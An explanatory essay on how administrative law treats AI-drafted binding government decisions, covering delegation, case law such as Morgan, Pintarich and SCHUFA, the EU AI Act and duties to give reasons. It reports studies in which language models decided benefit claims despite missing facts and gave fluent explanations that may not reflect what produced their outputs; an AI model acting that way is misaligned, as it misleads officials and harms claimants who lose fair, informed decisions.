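# How AI assistants should support officials drafting binding government decisions

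## Binding decisions and where AI enters the drafting

Government agencies decide large numbers of individual cases, such as who receives unemployment benefit, who may build on a plot of land, how much tax a company owes, and whether a factory broke a safety rule. Traditionally, an official read the file and wrote the decision, often using a template. Many officials can now also use a large language model, the kind of text-producing AI behind ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. When such a model summarises the file, searches policy, or writes part or all of the decision, it is a drafting assistant. How it should behave depends a good deal on administrative law, which governs how public authorities use their powers, because that law determines what the official is supposed to do.

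### What makes a decision binding

A binding decision is an act of a public authority that determines someone's legal rights or duties. Examples include benefit denials, permits and tax assessments. The deciding official is the person who has the legal power to make the decision and is accountable for it. The affected person is the person or body whose rights or duties the decision determines.

Legal systems draw this line in broadly similar places. In German law, an administrative act is a measure by which an authority regulates an individual case, with direct legal effect outside the administration. The US *Administrative Procedure Act* defines an "order" as an agency's final disposition of any matter other than rule making, and includes licensing in that definition.

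The word "final" matters in that definition. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the Corps had formally ruled on whether a piece of land contained federally protected waters. A trial court dismissed the landowners' challenge because it thought the ruling was not final. The Supreme Court disagreed. Under the test it applied, a final action must complete the agency's decision-making, and it must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences.

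Most other government writing fails one condition or both. A caseworker's memo recommending denial, however firm, does not complete the decision. General advice from a helpline usually doesn't determine anyone's rights, and a letter acknowledging receipt of a form does neither. The boundary is not always clear, since the ruling in *Hawkes* counted as final even though it neither granted nor refused a permit. Some governments also use a broader definition. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any decision that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. That includes the decision to open an investigation into someone's conduct, which would probably not count as final in an American court.

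A model can write a denial as quickly as a helpline reply and in the same tone, but only the denial takes effect against the recipient unless they challenge it in time.

### One decision from claim to appeal

For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department to write realistic unemployment claims for testing AI systems. In one claim, a worker quits within a week of a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. The employer says the cut is permanent and was made for budget reasons. The local rate for the job is $32 to $38 an hour. The worker's eligibility for benefits depends on whether the cut was unreasonable and whether the worker objected to it rather than accepting the new terms.

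The case begins with an application, here the worker's claim, whereas an enforcement case would begin with a charge or a notice of violation. The official then gathers evidence from worker and employer statements, pay records, and answers to follow-up questions. The record is all the material before the official when deciding.

The hearing comes next, and may be a formal session with witnesses or just a phone call or an exchange of letters. Lawyers call the principle *audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side". Suttle and Lillis (2026) point out in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that this requires more than listening, because an official who has already made up their mind cannot give a fair hearing.

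The official then makes findings to settle the disputed facts and applies the rule to those findings to reach an outcome. In the pay-cut case, the findings are the hard part. Under Colorado's guidance, adjudicators should consider whether the employer cut one person's pay or the pay of everyone in the same class of work. The facts above don't establish this or whether the worker objected, so a careful adjudicator would have to go back and ask.

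Once there is an outcome, the official writes a statement of reasons, which gives the findings and grounds for the decision, and sends notice to the affected person. The period for appealing usually begins with that notice. An appeal body inside or close to the agency can often look at the facts again. Judicial review, which may follow, is narrower because a court examines whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one.

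### Where a drafting assistant can enter

Summarising the evidence is the lightest use of AI. The official still decides everything, but works from a shorter text that a model selected. If the summary left out an email in which the worker protested about the cut, the official would have no particular reason to look for it. Using AI to search policy gives it slightly more influence, because the passages it returns shape which questions the official thinks to ask. An official who never sees Colorado's guidance about other workers in the same class may never raise the point. The UK Home Office has piloted both kinds of tool for asylum cases.

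Proposing an outcome is a much bigger step, because the assistant then weighs the facts against the rule, which is the job the law gave to the official. The official only agrees or disagrees. One safeguard remains if the official has to write the reasons unaided, since they may discover while writing that the reasons do not support the outcome.

Having the assistant write reasons for an outcome the official has already chosen removes that safeguard. A statement of reasons involves many small judgements, such as which witness to believe, which of the worker's arguments needs an answer, and which fact decides the result. If the model makes them, the official may sign grounds they never considered. Since the official still chose the outcome, one could reasonably argue about which of the two uses hands over more. In the most extreme use, the assistant writes the whole draft, including the findings,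 outcome and reasons, and the official contributes only by reviewing it.

Under Canada's rules on automated decisions, a decision is partly automated if a system gives the official a summary, score or recommendation, even if a person makes the final decision. The rules cover a summary of a client's information for an eligibility officer, but not a summary of a news article for colleagues. Canada's immigration department (IRCC) also limits what its tools may do. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, they may flag simple, low-risk files for a quick decision by an officer, but they may not refuse an application or recommend refusing one.

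### How language models differ from older systems

Agencies automated decisions long before language models arrived. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, sort the systems into five classes:

- Hand-coded systems follow rules that programmers wrote. The benefits platforms of Florida, Texas and California are examples.
- Glass-box systems learn their rules from data, but experts can still inspect them. A tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scores families from 1 to 20 for risk of child abuse or neglect, and auditors can see which variables push a score up.
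- Black-box systems learn rules that even experts cannot usefully inspect.
- General-purpose systems, including language models, are black boxes with broad training, usually by an outside company, that an agency adapts to its own tasks.
- Agentic systems are general-purpose systems that also act over many steps, for instance by querying databases.

The older kinds of system typically return a result, such as "ineligible" or a risk score of 17. Any explanation the affected person gets comes from a template or an official. German law excuses authorities from giving reasons for a decision they issue with automatic equipment if the individual case does not call for reasons.

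This did not make the older systems safe. Michigan's automated unemployment system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of fraud, as Afane and colleagues recount, and Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful welfare debts from averaged income. But a properly built decision tree had one real virtue, which was that it stopped when a required fact was missing. (Michigan's designers had built in no such check.)

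Language models tend to decide cases even when they lack the information to do so. Afane and colleagues gave four leading AI platforms the relevant Colorado statutes, regulations and official guidance, then removed necessary facts from some of the cases. On average, the systems correctly responded that more information was needed in only 15% of those cases. Otherwise, they mostly declared the claimant eligible or ineligible. More elaborate prompting improved results on the incomplete cases but also made the systems withhold decisions in clear ones. A procedure that forced the system to list missing information before making any determination worked better, getting 89% of all cases right. The problem can therefore be fixed, but an official who pastes a file into a general chatbot should not assume that the chatbot uses such a procedure.

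The other difference is the prose. *Judge AI* (2026) compared GPT's one-paragraph rationales in a mock appeal with those human subjects had written in earlier experiments, and found them about equally clear and sophisticated. This was an impression from reading them, not a blind test, but few people who have used these models will find the result surprising. Human rationales are not always reliable either, since the earlier research found three judges whose decisions did not match the reasoning they gave.

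Models can also write for whichever side the user wants. Suttle and Lillis had models argue both sides of 15 legal questions on which appeal judges in the United States, England and Wales, or Ireland had disagreed. They wanted arguments of varying quality to test how easily other models, acting as judges, were swayed. If a model can argue both for granting a benefit and for denying it, how well a denial reads is weak evidence that denial was right.

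Asking the model to explain itself does not solve this problem either. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that a language model's explanation of an output may not reflect what produced it, but can still sound authoritative because it is fluent. They worry that such explanations feed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it.

### How much governments use them

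The best public figures on government use of AI come from the United States, where federal agencies must list their uses each year. The 2025 inventory, which the White House budget office (OMB) released in April 2026, has 3,611 entries. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 of them, or 12.3%, as "high-impact", the label for uses that need extra safeguards. Seventeen of the Social Security Administration's uses, about half of its list, support service delivery and benefits processing.

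The growth rate is uncertain. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105%, from 1,757 the year before. Brookings gives 69%, which implies a 2024 total of slightly more than 2,100. Some of the increase comes from changes in reporting, which is how NASA's spokeswoman explained the agency's jump from 18 entries to 425 in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many entries are also still plans. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number deployed or piloted at 1,818.

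The inventory probably undercounts the use of AI for drafting. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) does not require agencies to list each use of off-the-shelf commercial products unless it is high-impact. FedScoop reported that, according to an OMB official, more than three quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. If an official asks Copilot to turn case notes into a denial letter, that use might therefore not have its own entry.

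An agency classes a use of AI as high-impact if the output serves as the "principal basis" for a decision. It can say that the official was the principal basis and the model only helped with the wording. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had moved out of the riskier category since 2024, more than half of them on this ground. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the analysis, called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the system is part of the decision-making process at all. Canada uses roughly that test. Under the American test, the inventory doesn't show how many binding decisions a model has helped to write.

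### Why agencies want the tools

The case for using AI to help draft decisions is strong, first because it can reduce delay. During the pandemic, unemployment systems across the United States could not keep up with the volume of claims. Nevada, with more than 40,000 unemployment appeals waiting, adopted a tool that recommends a decision in about two minutes, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*. For someone who has lost a job, a four-month wait on a valid claim has the same effect as a denial during those months, except that the person receives no reasons and often has no decision to appeal. The benefits of any safeguard that slows officials down therefore have to justify the harm caused by the added delay.

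The loss of expert staff makes the delay harder to fix by other means. Caputo notes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) that the US federal government is shedding these staff just as it takes up AI. Their expertise is slow to replace. Afane and colleagues repeat the story of a California claims processor who, after 17 years there, still referred questions to senior colleagues, citing inexperience.

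Consistency is another aim. Two officials can decide the same file differently, which is unfair to whoever gets the stricter result. IRCC hopes for greater consistency as well as shorter waits, and reports that its automation has assessed more than 7 million applications, using if-then rules that its analysts derived with machine learning. But consistency does harm if the shared rule is wrong, as happened in Michigan.

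Caputo argues, more ambitiously, that AI could make government faster and its decisions easier to scrutinize. Agencies need expertise to handle complicated problems, but that expertise makes their decisions hard for courts and the public to follow. The usual remedy, more procedure, produces longer documents and slower government. Caputo thinks agencies could use AI to work through masses of claims, while courts, legislators and the public use it to search the resulting records for weak assumptions. That would require testing in each field and much better documentation of the AI systems than agencies keep today. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the risk information that OMB already requires.

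Fact-finding can take officials longer than writing. Afane and colleagues argue that it was the pandemic bottleneck in unemployment insurance, where officials must determine why the worker left, what the employer can document, and whose account fits the evidence. Faster drafting relieves that bottleneck only if officials use the time saved to ask questions. New Hampshire is testing an assistant that collects fuller information at the start of a claim, which seems better suited to the problem. In the pay-cut case, an assistant would help most by pointing out that nobody has asked whether the worker objected.

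An assistant that does this will sometimes slow the official down, but agencies buy these tools mainly for speed. This conflict affects three design questions: whether the assistant should disclose its part in the decision, whether it should press officials for their own reasons before it writes any, and whether it should resist rubber-stamping, where an official approves a draft without examining whether it is right.

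## Who makes the decision when a model writes the draft

A basic rule of administrative law is that if a statute gives a power to a particular official, that official must exercise it personally. The UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2025) explains in *AI and Public Law* that if somebody else takes the decision, the person whom the legislature chose can shed responsibility for it.

No large government could apply this rule strictly, so the law relaxes it. AUSPUBLAW's *Departmental advice in ministerial decision making*, an article on an Australian public law blog, distinguishes three arrangements:

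- Under delegation, the official passes the power to someone else, who then decides in their own right. Legislation has to authorise this.
- Under agency, someone else exercises the power in the official's name.
- With assistance, the official still makes the decision but relies on other people to collect and summarise the material.

Agencies generally treat AI drafting tools as assistance, and this is often accurate. It is less accurate when a tool proposes the outcome or writes it into a letter.

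### Civil servants who act as the minister

The leading British case on agency is *Carltona* (1943). During the Second World War, the government requisitioned a factory from the food company Carltona. A civil servant had made the decision, and the company objected that the responsible minister had never considered the matter. The Court of Appeal rejected the objection because ministers have too many functions to perform them all personally. The civil servant's decision therefore counts in law as the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it.

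Illingworth stresses in *Medieval institutions* that when a civil servant decides for a minister, the minister delegates nothing, because the civil servant acts as the minister's "alter ego". English councils, by contrast, get their powers to delegate mainly from express provisions in local government legislation, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *Delegation of functions*.

A statute can also require the minister to decide personally. *R v Adams* (2020) concerned the detention without trial of the Irish republican Gerry Adams in 1973. The legislation let the Secretary of State make a detention order and let certain junior ministers sign it. A junior minister had signed the order against Adams, but the Secretary of State had not considered the case. The UK Supreme Court held that the order was invalid because making an order was a separate act from signing it, and the Secretary of State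 had to make it personally. The court quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape.

In *Davis* (2023), Australia's High Court considered the immigration minister's personal power to replace a tribunal's decision with a more favourable one. According to the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, junior officials screened requests to use this power, and the ones in dispute never reached the minister. The High Court ruled that the officials had gone too far by judging whether cases were exceptional enough to deserve the minister's attention, because only the minister could decide that. The ruling is relevant to any plan to have a model sort files by whether they deserve an official's attention.

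Under the *Carltona* doctrine, a civil servant can act as the minister's alter ego, but Sales warns against assuming that a model can too. Nor should anyone assume that a power to delegate to a person covers a machine, since legislators mostly did not have machines in mind. Illingworth goes further and argues that the doctrine is inadequate for decisions that algorithms make or help to make. The doctrine relies on a chain of responsible people. A minister can question a civil servant about a decision and discipline them for a bad one, but neither has much meaning for a language model.

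Assistance is therefore legally safer, and Sales thinks legal power may cause little trouble where an active human decision-maker uses AI as an aid. Officials have long had wide legal freedom to use such aids. In *McQueen* (2024), Australia's High Court held that a minister who decided personally could rely on the department's summary instead of reading the applicant's own documents. But in *Peko-Wallsend* (1986), the same court ruled against a minister whose department had left a mining company's important submission out of its briefing, even though the minister did not know about the omission. An official who relies on a model's summary probably takes the same risk.

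### "The one who decides must hear"

American courts dealt with a similar problem in a long dispute over the maximum rates the Secretary of Agriculture had set for livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents alleged that the Secretary had signed the rate order without hearing or reading any of the evidence or arguments, and that he knew only what employees had told him.

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the Secretary of Agriculture's order would be invalid if, as alleged, he had made it without considering the evidence. The statute required a "full hearing", so one official could not weigh the evidence while another, who had not considered it, made the findings. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear." Assistants could take, sift and analyse evidence, as long as the Secretary considered and appraised the evidence that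 justified the findings.

The case went back to the trial court, where the Secretary testified. The record had about 10,000 pages of oral evidence and more than 1,000 pages of statistics. He testified that he had "dipped into it from time to time", read the agents' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument at home, and talked to his staff. He had then signed 180 findings that the Bureau of Animal Industry had written, changing only a few of the rates. He said the order represented "my own independent reactions to the findings" of the Bureau's men.

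Many officials who sign a model's draft could say much the same. When the case returned in 1938, the Supreme Court accepted this part of his conduct. It assumed he understood the evidence well enough, and added that courts should not probe an official's mental processes if the official gave the hearing the law required.

The court struck down the order for another reason. The Bureau had run the government's side of the case, and the agents had no chance to answer its proposed findings because they didn't see them until the order arrived. An agency could easily repeat this mistake with a drafting assistant if its enforcement team prompts a model to write findings against a factory and the official who is supposed to be neutral signs them. That would be no fairer to the factory than if the team had written the findings itself.

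By 1941 the Secretary had issued a new order, and the trial court had again let the agents question him about how he had studied the record. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said he should never have been questioned about this. The Court reasoned that nobody may cross-examine a judge about how they reached a decision, and that officials doing similar work deserve the same respect. Later courts have allowed such questioning only in narrow circumstances, such as when there is a strong showing of bad faith.

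Under the *Morgan* cases, therefore, the official must consider the evidence, but this duty is hard to enforce because the affected person can rarely ask whether the official did so. That was perhaps tolerable when 180 findings took a bureau of experts many weeks to write. If a model can write them in a few minutes, a busy official can neglect the duty much more easily, and courts are no better able to detect it.

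### A letter that nobody decided to send

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered an official's state of mind and concluded that there had been no decision. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. An official discussed the debt with both of them, then typed some details into a computer template and had a letter sent.

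The letter stated that a payment of A$839,115.43 by the end of January 2015 would be accepted. It described this sum as a "payout figure" that included an estimated interest charge. Pintarich took the letter to his bank, relied on it to borrow money, and paid on time.

The official had never read the letter. He testified that he did not know it would mention interest and had made no decision about cancelling the interest. He did not think he had the authority to do so, although he did. The tax office later said it had issued the letter in error, and eventually cancelled only part of the interest.

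Pintarich lost by two judges to one. The majority agreed with him that the letter, read naturally, meant the payment would settle everything. But they held that a decision to cancel interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The official had reached a conclusion about when Pintarich should pay the tax, but not about the interest. The majority conceded that the result might seem unfair, but said this type of situation was unlikely to arise very often.

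Justice Kerr, who dissented, doubted that. He thought a court should ask whether the official had authority, whether the act fell within the agency's normal practice, and whether people outside the agency would take it for a decision. An official who dictates a letter and signs it unread has still made a decision, even if the typist typed something different. Otherwise an agency could disown its letters by pointing to what its staff had privately thought. He also thought the legal idea of a decision had to change as machines took over parts of the work, and noted that one Australian statute already treats a computer program's decision as the agency's.

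The High Court declined to hear Pintarich's further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018). The majority's test therefore stands, though the majority judges accepted that it might not fit every legal question about decisions.

*Pintarich* has limited implications for model-written drafts. An official who reads "claim denied", agrees, and signs without reading the three pages of grounds underneath has still reached a conclusion about the claim. The test covers outcomes that nobody chose, but does not obviously cover reasons that nobody considered. Kerr's approach seems better for the affected person in cases like Pintarich's, where the letter gives them something. A person who receives a denial might instead want to prove that no decision exists, but would first need evidence that the official did not read it.

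### Chinook and the Canadian courts

Canadian courts have considered software-assisted decisions many times, mostly because of Chinook, a tool visa officers use to view application information and prepare their reasons. In *Haghshenas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (Federal Court of Canada, 2023), an Iranian businessman challenged the refusal of a work permit. He wanted to start an elevator installation and service company in British Columbia. The officer called his revenue projections speculative, noting that he forecast more than $540,000 in first-year profit without evidence of any potential client.

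The applicant argued, among other things, that AI had helped to produce the refusal. Justice Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, but found that an officer had made the decision. He considered the use of AI irrelevant, because a court on judicial review examines whether the process was fair and the decision reasonable. He wrote that to hold otherwise "would elevate process over substance."

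*Haghshenas* supports the use of language models less than it appears to. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reports that the immigration department describes Chinook as a tool based on Microsoft Excel that does not recommend outcomes or use AI to make decisions. According to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook worked. So the judge was willing to assume that AI had played a part, but he did not have to consider a tool that proposes the outcome, let alone one that writes the refusal.

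Later applicants have done best when they challenged the officer's reasons instead of the software. Karas and Asadi describe several such cases, including two study permit refusals in 2023. In *Safarian*, the officer's notes were mostly boilerplate that appeared to come from Chinook. Boilerplate is not unlawful in itself, but the court found the reasons illogical and set the refusal aside. In *Khosravi*, the officer had not responded to the applicant's explanation of why she wanted to change careers. The judge did not find that Chinook had caused this failure, but warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application.

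General complaints about Chinook have failed. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant had no evidence that it had made the officer miss anything important. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* describes another case, in which the applicant objected that her relatives had received largely the same decisions as she had. The court replied that the family had relied on the same documents, so different reasons would have been more worrying, and dismissed her concerns about Chinook as speculation.

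Karas (2026) notes in *AI and accountability* that applicants have to show how the technology affected their case, but often cannot get the information they would need to do so. In *Mehrara* (2024), the court set aside a refusal because the officer had not answered detailed evidence about the applicant's career plans. It held that the applicants did not need the material that Chinook had generated, though the judge cautioned that systematically deleting such material may not be best practice. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about the tool.

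The Canadian approach is easy to apply, does not punish agencies for using better software, and gives applicants a remedy when the reasons fail to address their evidence. But it works best when careless use of a tool leaves traces in the text, as it seems to have done in *Safarian*. A language model can write a specific, courteous paragraph about the applicant's career plan even if the officer has not read the plan, and a court that looks only at the text could miss this.

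### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents to it, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. German law, for instance, permits fully automated administrative acts where legislation allows them and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement.

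In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice limited how far an agency can rely on a person taking the final step to argue that its processing was not "solely" automated.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A woman who had been turned down for a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since it only supplied information to the businesses that did.

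The Court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only preparation for the decision, Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA, because the bank had refused the loan. But the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, so the woman would have nobody to ask for an explanation.

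There is a good argument that the same reasoning covers a model's draft that includes an outcome, such as "deny." Such a draft indicates the decision more directly than a credit score does, and if officials adopt nearly every draft, the model in practice determines the outcome. But *SCHUFA* concerned two separate companies and a commercial contract. An agency that runs its own drafting assistant controls both the draft and the decision, so the affected person at least knows where to direct questions. It is unsettled whether the courts will extend the ruling this far. Article 22 also protects only individuals, so a company disputing a permit refusal usually cannot rely on it.

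A high rate of agreement does not prove that officials rely too heavily on the drafts. If 98% of the drafts are right, careful officials will sign about 98% of them. A better test is whether officials catch the errors in the other 2%. An agency could check this by having experienced staff redo a sample of cases without seeing the drafts, then comparing their results with the model's drafts and the original officials' decisions.

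### The AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks

The EU's AI Act is more lenient about preparation. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including evaluating eligibility for public benefits and helping authorities examine asylum and visa applications. But it exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision, and meets one of several conditions. One condition is that the system is intended for a "preparatory task" to the assessment. The Act's recitals give examples such as indexing, searching and translating files. Another covers systems that improve the result of work a person has already completed, for instance by polishing the language of a finished document.

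The exemption clearly covers a tool that finds the relevant policy or translates a claimant's letter, but not one that recommends denial, because a recommendation is meant to influence the outcome. Whether it covers a tool that summarizes files depends on what the summary contains. A plain chronology looks preparatory, but describing the claimant's account as inconsistent is already part of the assessment.

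The exemption has some firm limits:

- It never applies to a listed system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their reliability or behaviour.
- A provider that relies on it must document why the system is not high-risk.
- An agency that takes a general-purpose chatbot and repurposes it for a high-risk use can become the provider in the eyes of the law, and take on the provider's duties.

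The list also omits many kinds of decisions, such as building permits and ordinary tax assessments, so the high-risk rules will often not apply to a model that drafts these, even without an exemption.

The classification matters because the high-risk rules include human oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, explain that providers must enable the people overseeing a high-risk system to stay aware of automation bias. They argue that this bias can be especially influential where the law assumes a human decides but a machine steers the decision. A draft that already contains an outcome fits that description fairly well. An agency that labels a tool producing such drafts "preparatory" would remove the safeguard where people most need it.

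### "The official signed, so the official decided"

Agencies have a ready answer to anyone who asks who made a decision. Set out in full, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Only the official has the legal power to decide.
2. By signing, the official adopts the draft, including its outcome.
3. Adopting a draft is a way of deciding, whoever wrote it.
4. Therefore the official decided.

The law can assign a decision to an official who does not actually make it. The Secretary of Agriculture had the power to set stockyard rates, but the Supreme Court held in 1936 that his order would be invalid if he had considered neither evidence nor argument.

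A signature is good evidence that the official adopted the text, and courts are right to presume this in ordinary cases because they could hardly function otherwise. But the presumption can fail. The official in *Pintarich* sent out a sentence he did not know was there, and in *Adams* the person who signed was not the person who had to decide.

The argument's central claim is that adopting a draft amounts to deciding. Its defenders can point to long-accepted practice, since ministers sign letters that civil servants wrote and judges sometimes adopt text from their clerks. They can then ask why a model's draft should be treated differently.

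The best reply is that when a minister signs a civil servant's draft after a quick glance, a trained person who answers to the minister has normally read the file and weighed the case. Under *Carltona*, that person may even have had the authority to decide it. If an official signs a model's draft after a quick glance, no human may have weighed the case. Sales notes that a decision-maker may take advice but may not let the adviser dictate the result, and recalls a Home Secretary who acted as a "rubber stamp" for advice, though that advice came from other people.

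The official who signs a decision will take the blame for it, whoever made it, but this is often a weak reason to check the draft. Most affected people never challenge a decision, those who do can rarely question the official, and the official may feel more pressure from a manager who counts closed files each week than from a judge.

The argument is sound insofar as it stops an agency from disowning a document it has sent out by blaming the software, and Kerr's dissent seems right on this point. But it doesn't follow that the agency should be able to use the signature as proof that the official considered the file, because a signature can bind the agency without showing how the decision was made.

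### Three drafts of the same case

Suppose that a drafting assistant handles the Colorado pay-cut case in three different ways.

In one version, the draft contains no outcome. It sets out both sides' statements and the local pay rates, quotes the state's guidance, and notes that nobody has asked whether the worker objected. This is assistance under every approach above. The main danger is an omission like the one in *Peko-Wallsend*. But a draft can leave out the word "deny" and still not be neutral. If it states that the worker "accepted the new terms", it has settled the disputed fact that decides the case, and the official may do no more than write down the consequence.

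In another version, the draft recommends denial because the worker has not shown that they objected. If the official goes back to the file, sees that nobody asked the worker whether they objected, and asks, the official has plainly made their own decision. The same is true if the official checks the file and agrees with the draft. If the official accepts the recommendation without checking, that might still be a decision under *Pintarich*, because the official did conclude that the claim should fail. An English court could treat it as dictation by the adviser. In an EU country, the question under *SCHUFA* would be whether officials there draw strongly on such recommendations, which depends on the office's habits as much as on this one file.

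The last version is a finished denial letter with findings, reasons and a space for the signature. An official who checks it against the file may lawfully sign it, much as the Secretary signed his 180 findings. If the official signs it unread, the result depends on the legal system. The *Pintarich* majority might find that no decision was made. Kerr would find that there was one, which the worker could then challenge. A Canadian court would read the reasons and might well uphold them if they made sense. The European argument that the model made the decision would be strongest here.

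A decision letter looks the same whether or not the official checked it, so the affected person and the court can learn almost nothing from it about who decided. The assistant can be designed to leave the outcome blank until the official enters one, so that someone at least has to reach a conclusion before there is a letter to sign.

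## What the law asks of an official's reasons

Courts rarely question officials about how they reached a decision, so they judge it mainly by the statement of reasons. The affected person usually has no other explanation of the decision either. If a model writes the statement, the legal requirements for its content matter a great deal, and so does whether anyone checks that it is true.

### Why officials must give reasons

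One purpose of requiring reasons is to discipline the decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that an official who decides whether to end someone's welfare benefits should state reasons and indicate the evidence behind them. Mashaw explains this in *Reasoned Administration* (2007) as a safeguard against sham hearings. Officials who must connect an outcome to the evidence sometimes find that they can't. Frederick Schauer notes in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009) that judges say such a judgment "will not write". A language model can draft plausible reasons for almost any judgment, so an official who relies on one may not notice when the evidence doesn't support the outcome.

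Reasons also help the affected person decide whether to appeal, and on what grounds. If the worker in the Colorado pay-cut case learns that the claim failed because they accepted the new terms, they can send in the email in which they protested, but if they learn only that they are "ineligible", they have to guess why. Caputo argues that an explanation tailored to the case helps claimants notice the agency's mistakes and keeps appeals focused on the points in dispute. Current models can write such an explanation if they have the file, the criteria, and the findings that led to the denial.

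Courts also need reasons, because they cannot tell whether a decision was arbitrary without knowing its basis. Giving reasons also pushes officials to treat like cases alike. Schauer explains that a reason is nearly always broader than the decision it supports, so giving one creates a commitment for later cases, much as a promise does. If a draft denial contains the sentence "a pay cut made for budget reasons is not unreasonable," that reason would count against every worker whose employer cut pay because it was short of money. Schauer is writing about courts, and one benefits letter commits an agency to far less than a judgment commits a court. But if the same sentence appears in thousands of model-written letters, it becomes agency policy without anyone having chosen it.

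Mashaw thinks these purposes leave out the most important one, which is respect. Officials who use power over people without giving reasons treat them as objects of the law, even though those people can judge for themselves whether a decision makes sense. He therefore wants people to have a right to reasons even when they can't demand a hearing or go to court. On this view, it should also matter whether anyone at the agency believes the reasons it sends out, though Mashaw was writing long before a machine could compose them.

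### Four things people call "the reason"

Suppose an official denies the pay-cut claim in the belief that the worker never objected. The official believes this because a model's summary left out the worker's email. Months later the worker appeals, and the agency's lawyer notices that the worker had also filed the claim late. The lawyer argues that this was why the agency denied it. Four different things are now in play:

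- An explanation is an account of how the outcome arose. Here it includes the faulty summary, and it might include the official's monthly target for closed files.
- A motivating reason is a consideration that the official actually treated as counting in favour of the outcome. Here it is the belief that the worker had not objected.
- A justification is a ground that would support the outcome, whether or not anyone thought of it. The late filing may be one.
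- A post hoc rationalisation is a ground that someone supplies after the decision and that did not move the decision-maker. The lawyer's argument is an example.

In a good decision, the same fact can lead the official to the outcome, justify it and explain it. But a fact can also explain a decision without justifying it. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) uses legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe's distinction between how someone made a decision and why. A technical account of which words in the file most affected a model's draft would answer the "how" question, but it would not tell a worker why the law denies them benefits.

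Because courts can see when an official gave reasons but not what the official's motives were, "post hoc" in American case law often just means late. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Secretary of Transportation had approved a highway without writing down his reasons, and the government later offered sworn statements from him and other officials. The Supreme Court called these post hoc rationalisations and refused to decide the case on them. The statements might have been honest, but nobody could tell whether they were.

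A drafting assistant makes the date of the stated grounds a much weaker guide to whether they influenced the decision. An official can decide on a denial at 10:00, get the best available grounds from a model a minute later, and sign the letter at 10:05. Those grounds played no part in the official's choice, yet they appear in the original letter with the right date.

### The agency's own grounds

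Between 1937 and 1940, managers of an American utility holding company bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise it. The plan the SEC approved converted everyone else's preferred shares into shares of the new company, but required the managers to surrender theirs for what they had paid plus 4% interest. The SEC conceded that the managers had acted honestly and paid a fair price, but said it was applying principles that courts had established for people in positions of trust.

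In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Supreme Court found that the cases the SEC had cited established no such rule. The SEC's lawyers also argued that its long experience with reorganisations justified a strict rule. The Court accepted that it might have, but the SEC had not relied on that experience when making the order, and a court must judge an order on the grounds the agency gave. Courts give other institutions more leeway. Kevin Stack points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds Congress never stated, and may uphold a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason.

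Under *Chenery*, an agency must defend a decision in court on the reasons it gave when it made the decision, even if a model drafted them. Suppose a federal official denies a disability claim because medical tests show only a mild condition, but the model's draft relies on three missed appointments and the official signs it anyway. If the file shows that the claimant was in hospital on those dates, a court will probably set aside the denial, and the agency cannot defend it by pointing to the tests. Officials therefore have a practical reason to read drafts before signing them. However, *Chenery* does not guard against grounds that fit the file but that the official never considered.

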